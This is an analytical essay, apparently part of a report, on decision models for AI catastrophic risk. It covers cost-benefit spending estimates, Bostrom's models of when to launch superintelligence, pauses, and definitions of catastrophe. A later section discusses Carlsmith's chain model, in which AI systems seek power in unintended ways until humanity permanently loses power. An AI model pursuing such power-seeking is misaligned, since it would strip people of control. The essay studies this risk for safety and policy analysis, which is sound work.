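Governments usually face smaller decisions than whether to launch superintelligence. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether the United States should pay for a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion. Most of that would go towards preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion towards AI safety and governance.

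They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Fewer than 9 billion people are alive, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. They assume that the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value those lives using the "value of a statistical life", which government agencies derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

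The costs come before the benefits, so Shulman and Thornley discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, leaving $646 billion. They calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit to those people alone is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

The weakest input is the 0.1-point reduction, which is the authors' own judgement. They consider it cautious and think 0.5 points more realistic. For Americans alive today, the package breaks even at about 0.08 points, so the cautious figure leaves little room for error.

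The result also depends on whether a government values whole lives or, as health agencies often do, quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). At $100,000 per QALY, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit at about $412 billion, which just covers the cost. But if 80% of that again goes to Americans alive today, their share is only about $330 billion, which is less than the cost. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure of 0.5 points, their share would comfortably exceed the cost. With the cautious figure, a reader needs to know both whose benefits are counted and how much a QALY is worth to interpret a claim that the package is worthwhile.

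None of these totals include people in other countries, although the package would protect them too. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by the same 0.1 points. It is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. They also note that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide, and that this changed the balance of costs and benefits for important decisions.

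The economist Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, considers AI alone. In his preliminary model, a typical American divides her income between consumption and reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do her more good as consumption. At that point

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times v$$

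Here $s$ is the share of income she spends on reducing the risk, $\delta$ is the risk, $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and $v$ is the value of her remaining life in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times yearly consumption per person. With a 1% risk and a cautious $\eta$ of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so she should spend about 1.8% of her income.

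Optimal spending is much higher in Jones's full baseline, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, mainly because spending reduces risk far more effectively in it. He assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calls this baseline "selfish" because it gives no weight to future generations. When he adds a future population as large as the present one and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP.

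These percentages depend on an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones therefore ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million runs and wide ranges for the inputs. From the selfish perspective, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With the modest altruism included, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of zeros fell to 15%, so for some inputs, whether it is worth spending anything depends on the perspective.

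Neither the spending package nor Jones's baseline includes the benefits of AI. The omission is fair because neither model involves delaying AI, so the benefits are the same under every strategy. It would be a serious fault in a model of whether to launch AI. Because these models omit the benefits, a result such as "spend 15.8% of GDP" cannot be used as an argument for or against a pause.

### Counting future generations

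An impersonal perspective also counts future generations, which could include a great many people. *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom's critique of Bostrom's timing paper, quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. For that to be true, at least 10 million billion future lives must be at stake.

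Putting that number into the go/no-go model greatly changes the answer. Suppose those future people would live 100 years each, and that they would exist with or without superintelligence unless a launch killed everyone. A successful launch would give the 8 billion people alive today about 11 trillion more years of life, but a failed one would prevent a billion billion years of future life. Launching is then better only if the risk of failure is below about 1 in 90,000.

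The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the future is equally safe without superintelligence. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out from other causes, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the threshold would be about 10%. Whether existing people would live for 60 years or 1,400 was the most important input before, but it hardly matters under the impersonal perspective. The modeller instead needs to estimate the other threats to humanity. A modeller who takes this perspective also has a strong reason to consider later launch dates. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective if they make extinction less likely.

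For government spending, the two perspectives may lead to much the same policies. Shulman and Thornley compare a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a "strong longtermist" one, which treats the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. In principle, the longtermist policy would impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and they argue that voters in a democracy would not accept it. They also argue that it would reduce existential risk only slightly more than the ordinary policy, because the most effective measures are cheap enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

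Later measures also achieve less once earlier ones are in place. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and better monitoring would halve the second. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. Because of these diminishing returns, the spending advice is less sensitive to perspective than the launch decision, where counting future generations moved the threshold from 97% to almost nothing.

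### An impact inventory for AI models

The table below applies the Second Panel's idea to the go/no-go model and the two spending models.

| Consequence | Bostrom (go/no-go) | Shulman and Thornley | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people in a catastrophe | Counted worldwide | Counted for Americans | Counted for Americans |
| Longer lives thanks to AI | Counted | Left out | Left out of the baseline |
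| Money spent on prevention | Left out | Counted | Counted |
| Lives of future generations | Left out | Left out of the $517 billion | Counted only in the altruistic version |
| Existing people's wish for humanity to survive | Left out | Discussed separately | Counted only in the altruistic version |

A gap in the table is not a flaw if the consequence lies outside the model's stated perspective, so Bostrom's model can leave out future generations. Leaving out the last row is harder to justify, because the people who want humanity to survive already exist.

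### The dispute over Bostrom's framing

Several readers of the paper's online forum version objected that people want their children to have good lives, and that many want the world to carry on after they die. One critic imagined everyone becoming infertile but living happily until a natural death. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, yet a count of existing people's years of life would show no loss.

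Bostrom discusses concern for others in the paper. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might want an earlier one for the sake of a grandparent, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This argument works for concern about living relatives but not for a wish that humanity should survive, which has no opposite wish to balance it. Bostrom told his critics that he had left such preferences for a separate analysis.

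It is possible to estimate how much this omission matters. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as $k$ extra years of her own life. The condition for launching becomes

$$x < \frac{1360}{1400+k}$$

If $k$ is 40, meaning that she cares about humanity's survival as much as about all the life she has left, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%. She would have to value humanity's survival at 1,320 years of her own life to bring the threshold down to 50%. If the gain is 20 years instead, the same $k$ lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%. So the objection has considerably more force for someone who doesn't accept the 1,400 years or doesn't value each of them equally.

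How much people care about future people is hard to establish. In replies to critics, Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on climate change or nuclear waste, and often leave debts to later generations. The critics reasonably answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked respondents to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

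Shulman and Thornley also offer a way to count such concerns without adopting an impersonal perspective. Analysts can ask what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments and add that sum to the benefits. If each American would pay $5 a year for refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. Under this method, future people count as much as present people choose, which some will find too little.

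Critics also complained that readers can easily miss the assumption the result depends on. Bostrom replied that he had put it in the title, which refers to "existing people". The critics thought this insufficient because existing people care about the future, so readers cannot tell from the phrase that the model ignores that concern. They also pointed to the paper's conclusions, where Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and calls this the appropriate analogy, without adding "from a person-affecting perspective".

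Bostrom's case is stronger than his critics' on the first requirement, because the paper's abstract and the section on his evaluative framework both name the person-affecting perspective. The critics are right that the surgery comparison goes beyond what the model supports, even though the paper warns that its analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. One reader predicted that people would quote the result without its limits, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

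Bostrom's broader defence was that ethics is complicated and that it helps to analyse one view at a time. He said he would not claim that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible one, and that his earlier papers had analysed the impersonal view in the same way. Haggstrom calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" and argues that a researcher is responsible for which view he publishes first and which he postpones. This objection concerns Bostrom's priorities and would not make the model unsound, since an analyst may work from a narrow perspective as long as the conclusions stay within it.

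Haggstrom also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison is open to this objection because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, however good the odds. Bostrom answered a similar point by saying that one can work out how a choice would affect various people's interests without settling who ought to make it. That is correct, but it also means that a government or company could not cite the 97% threshold as permission to launch, even if it trusted every number in the model.

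## Strategies: which courses of action the model compares

The 97% threshold comes from comparing only two strategies, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A government has many others, such as waiting ten years, waiting until a system passes certain tests, or letting developers build a system without deploying it.

Under the Philips checklist, a model should compare all feasible strategies, including current practice. For AI, a model includes enough strategies when adding another would not change its advice. In place of current practice, it should include a realistic account of what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing new. It should also describe each strategy in enough detail for someone to carry it out. The research group Convergence Analysis suggests similar conditions for "theories of victory", its term for accounts of how humanity avoids an existential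 catastrophe. They should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable.

### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom's timing model lets the decision-maker pick any launch date. The trade-off is the one in the deploy-or-wait example, between a safer system and the ordinary deaths during the wait. As before, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly hazards of death before a launch and after a successful one, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1400. The chance that a launch today would kill everyone is $p_0$. Safety research lowers this risk at a rate $k$, so after $t$ years it is $p = p_0e^{-kt}$. The life expectancy of someone alive today is then

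$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-kt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years she could then expect to live.

To find the best date, consider someone who is alive when the risk is $p$, and ask whether she should want to wait a little longer. Per year of waiting, she gains one year of life before the launch, plus $kp/m_1$ years because the launch becomes safer. She loses $m_0(1-p)/m_1$ years, because she may die before a launch that would have gone well. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

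$$1+\frac{kp}{m_1}=\frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}$$

Multiplying by $m_1$ and solving for $p$ gives the risk at which to launch, and the time it takes to get there:

$$p^{*}=\frac{m_0-m_1}{k+m_0},\qquad t^{*}=\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{p_0}{p^{*}}$$

If today's risk is already at or below $p^{*}$, the best strategy is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and $k$ is 0.1. Each year of delay then gains about 71 years of life expectancy and loses 17.5, so waiting is well worth it. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, which takes about 9.5 years. At that point, the gain and the loss from another year of delay are both about 28 years.

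This agrees with the formula in Appendix A of the paper. The matching entry in Bostrom's table is 9.4 years, slightly less than 9.5, because he assumes the risk falls by 10% each year, which makes $k$ about 0.105. The forum version of the table appears to contain a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it lists a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives 31.4.

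Bostrom cites a simpler forerunner, published by Binder in 2021, which weighs the background risk that humanity accumulates while it waits against the one-off risk of the launch. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly background risk. If the launch risk falls at rate $k$ and the background risk is $m$, this happens when the launch risk reaches $m/(k+m)$, which is the rule above with $m_1$ set to zero. The two models still lead to very different launch times, because humanity's yearly risk of extinction is presumably much lower than a person's yearly risk of death. With a background risk of 0.2% a year and the same $k$ of 0.1, the launch would wait until its risk was about 2% under Binder's rule, compared with 19% in the example above.

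### Fast and slow safety progress

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When the rate of progress, $k$, is close to zero, waiting barely reduces the risk, so people do better to launch while they are still alive to benefit. The launch threshold then approaches the 97% of the go/no-go model. When $k$ is large, the threshold is low but the risk reaches it quickly. For a risk that starts at 50%, the wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8% a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3% a year, launching immediately is best.

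These two kinds of early launch differ greatly in risk. With progress of 90% a year, the best time to launch in the model is after 1.7 years, when the risk is about 1%. With progress of 1% a year, the best time is today, at a risk of 50%. Summarizing the results only as "short delays are usually best" leaves out this difference.

Bostrom recalculates the best delay as he adds assumptions about how to value future years. The table below shows his results for an initial risk of 50%.

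| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Also with diminishing value of extra life | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

All four versions lead to similar recommendations when progress is fast, but the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years across versions when progress is slow. A modeller who expects slow progress therefore shouldn't quote a date from only one version.

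### Weak comparators

A strategy can look good just because the modeller compared it with a poor alternative, as the drug did in the earlier vaccine example. Incremental comparison, the remedy in that example, also works for launch dates, with delay taking the place of cost. The table below uses the formula for $E(t)$ with a 50% risk today and $k = 0.1$.

| Strategy | Risk at launch | Life expectancy (years) | Change from the row above |
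|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | None | 40 | |
| Launch now | 50% | 700 | +660 |
| Wait 5 years | 30% | 866 | +166 |
| Wait 9.5 years | 19% | 899 | +33 |
| Wait 20 years | 7% | 807 | −92 |

Someone who wanted to launch now could truthfully report that doing so gains 660 years over never launching, but it loses 199 years compared with waiting 9.5 years. Supporters of a long pause could make the same mistake by reporting only that waiting 20 years gains 107 years over launching now, since it loses 92 years compared with waiting 9.5.

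The dispute over whether building superintelligence is like Russian roulette also comes from the choice of comparator. Bostrom points out that, unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, people who decline to build superintelligence are still in danger, because about 170,000 people die every day and other threats to humanity remain. This is a good objection to anyone who treats the absence of superintelligence as free of risk.

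But "never launch" is a weak comparison too, because few people propose it. The best-known call for a ban is the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bostrom notes that they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The fair comparison is therefore between an early launch and a late one. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. For an initial risk of 99%, the basic timing model recommends waiting about 16 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and about 36 years if it falls by 1% a year. It recommends never launching only if the risk does not fall at all.

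Companies are already trying to build potentially catastrophic AI systems, so "never launch" isn't the status quo. Suppose a government bans its own developers, but a foreign company will launch in five years regardless. Doing nothing and imposing the ban both lead to a launch within five years, so the ban's only value is any safety or delay it adds. The modeller has to forecast what happens without the policy, and that forecast needs as much scrutiny as the policy.

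### Moving fast, then pausing

In the basic model, developers could launch at any time. Bostrom then separates the time until they first have a system capable of superintelligence from any pause between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

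In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the pause has the four phases below. Applying the rule for $p^{*}$ to each phase gives the launch thresholds. The last column assumes an initial risk of 50%.

| Phase of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Launch if risk is below | Risk at end of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 2% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 8% | 26% |
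| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 32% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | 54% | |

During the first two phases the risk stays well above the threshold, so waiting is better than launching. When the third phase begins, the threshold jumps to 32% and the risk is only 26%, so the best strategy is to launch after 1.3 years. The risk is still high at that point, but further research would reduce it too slowly to justify the deaths during the wait.

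Bostrom's table also gives 1.3 years. The simple rule reproduces his results for all seven initial risks in this scenario, from no pause at 1% to a pause of 6.3 years at 80% and above. His calculation also includes discounting, a better quality of life after launch and diminishing value of extra years, but these refinements don't change the results here, which depend on when the research slows down.

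Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the first stage as well. Suppose the system is 20 years away by default, the initial risk is 50%, and safety research lowers it by 5% a year until the system exists. If the 20 years are fixed, the best pause afterwards is about 11 months. If the decision-maker can shorten the wait, the best strategy is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": obtain the system immediately, then pause for 1.3 years.

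Under the basic formula, the faster strategy gives people alive today a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, compared with 760 for the slower one, even though the risk at launch is 26% instead of 10%. The faster strategy would remain better unless rushing raised that risk above about 44%. Rushing might do that, but the model doesn't allow for it, because the pause brings the same rapid safety progress whether researchers have had 20 years to prepare or none.

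The faster strategy also fails the feasibility test as it stands, because nobody can shorten 20 years of development to nothing. Bostrom says that this first stage may be hard to influence and that the pause is more likely to be a deliberate choice. The recommendation to speed up also depends on the initial risk. If the system is five years away, safety research again lowers the risk by 5% a year, and the initial risk is 80%, it is best to use all five years and then pause for another 2.2. The advice to pause briefly once the system exists is therefore better supported than the advice to hurry towards it.

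### What makes a pause harmful

A row labelled "wait ten years" could describe several different strategies. Bostrom discusses a leading developer that uses part of its lead for extra precautions, a moratorium imposed by one government, and an international ban. He finds the developer's pause relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up, though he estimates that current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it can also last too long. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

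He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many of them would change an input to the timing model:

- Development may move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or compliance paperwork may crowd out real safety work. Either would lower $k$.
- The world may spend longer exposed to dangers from existing AI that better AI could have reduced. This would raise $m_0$.
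- Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. The risk would then jump just before the launch.
- A temporary moratorium may become permanent, which would leave people with the 40 years they have now.

Other harms on his list don't fit into the formula. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to accept a later one, and a strong enforcement body may push a country towards totalitarian rule. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research.

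The harms can be large enough to reverse the result. In the comparator table, waiting 9.5 years raised life expectancy from 700 years to 899. If the pause were so badly designed that $k$ fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the risk would still be 41% at the end of it, and life expectancy would be about 656 years. Launching now would have been better. A modeller who recommends a pause should therefore specify who must stop doing what, until when, and what safety work will continue. (Whether anyone could hold to such a pause is a further question.)

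### Longer life without superintelligence

The basic timing model treats superintelligence as the only route to a much longer life, but there may be others. A government could hold back superintelligence while funding research on ageing, or allow specialised medical AI but not more general systems. If such a strategy worked, people would have more time to wait for a safer launch.

Bostrom accepts this. In his example, if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. Five years at today's death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it would bring as many deaths as 9.5 years at today's rate, which is a small loss in return for 50 years of safety research.

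Bostrom also tests an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 1/1400 as soon as a capable system exists, even if it isn't launched. If that system exists today and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it rises to 14.9 years. For an initial risk of 99%, the three pauses are 6.3, 26.4 and 43 years.

He thinks a rapid fall in death rates is unlikely, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If death rates changed suddenly around the arrival of advanced AI, he would expect them to rise.

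This only partly answers the objection. Bostrom shows what would happen if death rates fell, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is. He also treats the fall as outside the decision-maker's control rather than something a government might pay for, so he never includes "pause and invest in medicine" as a separate strategy in the comparison.

Adding investment in medicine to the comparison could matter a good deal. If it halved $m_0$ to 1/80 from the start, with an initial risk of 50% and a $k$ of 0.1, the rule would be to launch at a risk of 10% after 15.6 years, instead of at 19% after 9.5 years. An immediate halving is much too optimistic, so a serious version would phase in the improvement and include its cost and its chance of failure.

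### Rules that depend on what is learned

All the strategies so far fix the launch date in advance. But a government that waits may also learn how dangerous the system is and can use that knowledge to decide when to launch.

Suppose a new system is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 5% risk of killing everyone, or dangerous, with an 85% risk. The developer can launch now or spend ten years rebuilding the system, which would bring the risk to 5% in either case. With Bostrom's death rates, launching now gives a life expectancy of 1,330 years if the system is safe and 210 if it is dangerous, for an average of 770. Rebuilding gives 1,045 years in both cases, so without further information the developer should rebuild.

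A perfect and instant test would allow a better strategy, which is to launch if the system is safe and rebuild if it is dangerous. The average would then be about 1,187 years, or 143 more than rebuilding regardless. Decision analysts call this difference the expected value of perfect information:

$$\text{EVPI}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_a U(a,\theta)\right]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[U(a,\theta)\right]$$

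Here $\theta$ is the unknown fact, in this case whether the system is dangerous. In the first term the decision-maker learns $\theta$ before choosing a strategy $a$, and in the second she chooses without knowing it.

Real tests take time and give some wrong results. If the perfect test took a year, and the developer could not start rebuilding until it was over, the gain would fall from 143 years to 114. If the test also wrongly failed 10% of safe systems and wrongly passed 20% of dangerous ones, the gain would be only 19 years. If it passed 30% of dangerous systems instead, the developer would do better to skip the test and start rebuilding.

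Information is also worthless if it can't change the decision. If the dangerous system had a risk of only 20%, launching it would give 1,120 years, still more than rebuilding would. The developer should then launch regardless of the test result, so there would be no reason to wait for it.

Bostrom builds a larger version of this problem. When the capable system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Safety work lowers the risk as in the phases above, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. For example, if a system were equally likely to have a risk of 20% or 80%, one pass would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 80%. After each result, the decision-maker updates her beliefs and chooses whether to launch or keep waiting.

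Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait before launch. In the scenario with the phases tabulated above, Bostrom finds that testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a second scenario, where the risk falls by 10% a year in the third phase instead of 5%, the best fixed pause is 6.3 years and testing shortens the average wait to 4.23. The wait with tests ranges from 1.6 years for systems whose initial risk is 1% to 6.1 years for those at 99%. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are still better off because they reach the benefits sooner.

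The gains in expected utility are small, between 0.06% and 3.58% across his eight scenarios. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that researchers could also learn from real tests what to work on next. His figures therefore don't reliably indicate how valuable good tests would be.

A model without such rules may recommend launching too soon, because it counts the deaths during a wait but not what people could learn by waiting. Or it may recommend the same long delay for every system, including those that tests would have shown to be fairly safe. In the example with two possible systems, rebuilding a safe one reduces life expectancy by 285 years with no benefit.

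Value-of-information calculations need probabilities, which may be hard to defend for AI. Convergence Analysis recommends also comparing strategies across several plausible futures, without relying on a single forecast. This can show, for example, that a strategy works only if safety research goes well. But the number of possible futures grows quickly as uncertain features are added. One study that the group reviews had 14 uncertain features with a total of 47 possible values, which gave more than 15 million combinations. Its researchers used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the comparison still depended on the experts' judgement about which futures were plausible.

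## Events: what can happen, in what order and how events depend on each other

Every model leaves out some events, and the modeller has to choose which. In Bostrom's timing model, only two bad things can happen: people die of ordinary causes, or a launch kills everyone. The model leaves out AI accidents that kill a million people and let the rest recover, and wars that interrupt the wait before launch.

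A reviewer can judge a model's choice of events by asking whether someone could tell afterwards if each event had happened, and whether the events together cover the main ways of reaching the outcome. The model should also follow the order in which events can happen and represent how one event makes another more or less likely.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A model needs to define its outcome first, because the other events matter only if they lead to it. Published definitions vary widely. Extinction means that everybody dies. In his six-step model of 2021, Carlsmith uses the broader term "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Under California's SB 53, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough for an event to count as catastrophic.

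The table below applies the three definitions to invented cases, assuming that AI contributed to each.

| Case | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? | Over SB 53's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack does $2 billion of damage and kills nobody | No | No | Yes |
| An engineered disease kills half of humanity, and the survivors rebuild | No | Probably not | Yes |
| AI systems take control for good, and people live on without a say | No | Very probably | Only if deaths or damage are also high enough |
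| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An estimate for one of these outcomes therefore provides little information about the others. A 10% chance might be good news if the outcome is a billion-dollar cyberattack, but it would be appalling if the outcome is extinction.

The definitions also differ in how easy they are to apply. Investigators can count deaths and damage after an incident, but they would still have to judge the AI system's part in it, because SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, covers risks that could plausibly contribute to such an event. Extinction is unambiguous, but nobody would be left to check the forecast. An existential catastrophe is the hardest to recognise, because in the first year after AI systems took control, nobody could be sure that humans had lost it permanently.

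A model's output also has to match the outcome it is supposed to measure. Suppose 1,000 small cyberattacks each do $1 million of damage in a year. Expected damage is $1 billion, and no single attack comes near SB 53's threshold. A 1% yearly chance of one attack that does $100 billion of damage has the same expected damage, but that attack would far exceed the threshold. A regulator who is given only the expected damage can't tell which of these situations applies.

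Vague wording causes similar trouble earlier in a model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the cyber thresholds that AI developers had published by 2025. Many depended on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", so two people could disagree about whether an AI system had crossed the threshold. A few were easier to check. For example, the coding company Magic referred to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta referred to software flaws that would take human experts at least a month to find.

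### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's model covers one route to existential catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended. It breaks that route into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
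| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
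| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is an ordinary rule of probability, in which $E_i$ is the $i$-th step:

$$P(E_1 \cap \dots \cap E_6) = P(E_1)\times P(E_2 \mid E_1)\times \dots \times P(E_6 \mid E_1,\dots,E_5)$$

Carlsmith's probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps depend on each other, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the 40% in the third row is his estimate for a world in which such systems are feasible and companies strongly want to deploy them. If each figure ignored the other steps, multiplying them would require the steps to be independent.

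In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. A change of that size needs no dramatic shift at any one step. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps, for example, would raise the product to 12%. (How far anyone can trust such inputs is a separate problem.)

Some of the model's steps define events more clearly than others. The fourth gives a figure for damage that people could check, but "much harder" in the third has no agreed measure, and the sixth is a value judgement. The model also stops at 2070 and omits catastrophes that people cause deliberately with AI, so the 5% is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

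### Does a chain of steps make catastrophe look unlikely?

In a chain like Carlsmith's, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them does not happen. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this setup in 2022. He thought it more accurate to treat catastrophe as the default and ask what must go right. Among other things, there must be some way to use advanced AI to make the world safe, researchers must learn to make AI systems do what they intend, and the organisation in the lead must act on that knowledge.

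He attached no probabilities to his list, but the change of framing could alter a risk estimate. Someone unsure about everything might answer "50%" to every question. Those answers give a risk of 1.6% if the questions are about six steps to catastrophe, but 98.4% if they are about six conditions for survival.

A chain of conditional probabilities doesn't have to produce a low probability. Someone who gives each of Carlsmith's steps 95% gets a 74% chance of catastrophe. If two models describe the same outcome and their probabilities are consistent, they must agree, whether the questions are about catastrophe or survival. The person who answered "50%" throughout was inconsistent, because the chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%.

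Soares's objection is still a good warning about how people estimate probabilities. Many avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%, so a model with more steps tends to produce a lower product. A person might give a step 80%, then give 80% to each half when a modeller splits the step in two. The product is then 64%, even though her views haven't changed. Asking her for the chance of survival, and for a direct estimate of the overall probability, would reveal the inconsistency.

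His objection also applies to coverage, where the reply is weaker. A single chain gives no probability to a catastrophe that skips a step. Suppose there were no strong general incentive to deploy dangerous systems, but one reckless group deployed one anyway. Carlsmith's second step would have failed, so the product of his six probabilities would leave out any catastrophe that followed. If routes that skip a step had a 3% chance in total, the risk would be about 8% instead of 5%, however carefully he had estimated those six probabilities.

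### A race between outcomes

A chain also doesn't specify when events happen, apart from its final deadline. Timing matters because some events prevent others from happening later. Medical statisticians call these competing risks. For example, a patient who dies of a heart attack this year can't die of cancer next year. Similarly, a nuclear war that ended civilisation would rule out a later AI catastrophe, and so might a reliable solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

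In 2023, Froolow rebuilt Carlsmith's model as a race between an AI catastrophe, other catastrophes and a solution to alignment. The AI catastrophe still requires Carlsmith's steps, but each step now has a duration as well as a probability. The other catastrophes include extinction from unrelated causes and a permanent totalitarian government, and their probabilities come from published estimates. The model simulates the race thousands of times and records which outcome comes first.

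Most of the inputs came from Froolow's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. He used the average answer for each step's probability and drew each date at random from the respondents' answers. He also assumed that advanced AI would arrive before 2070. With these inputs, a chain without dates gives a 9.8% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The race gives 6.7%, about a third lower.

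A model needs the spread of possible dates for each event, because the medians alone don't show how often one event comes before the other. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060. A modeller who used only these medians would conclude that the solution always comes too late, although about 20% of the answers had alignment coming first. If both events were bound to happen eventually, at constant hazard rates from 2023 that gave medians of 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, catastrophe would come first only 54% of the time.

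With constant hazards, the chance that an AI catastrophe comes first and happens within $T$ years is

$$P(T)=\frac{\lambda_C}{\lambda_C+\lambda_A+\lambda_O}\left(1-e^{-(\lambda_C+\lambda_A+\lambda_O)T}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_C$, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_O$ are the yearly hazards of an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and any other catastrophe. Suppose they are 1%, 3% and 0.2%. The chance of an AI catastrophe within 50 years is then 21% if the first of these events to happen prevents the others, compared with 39% if we ignore the other two.

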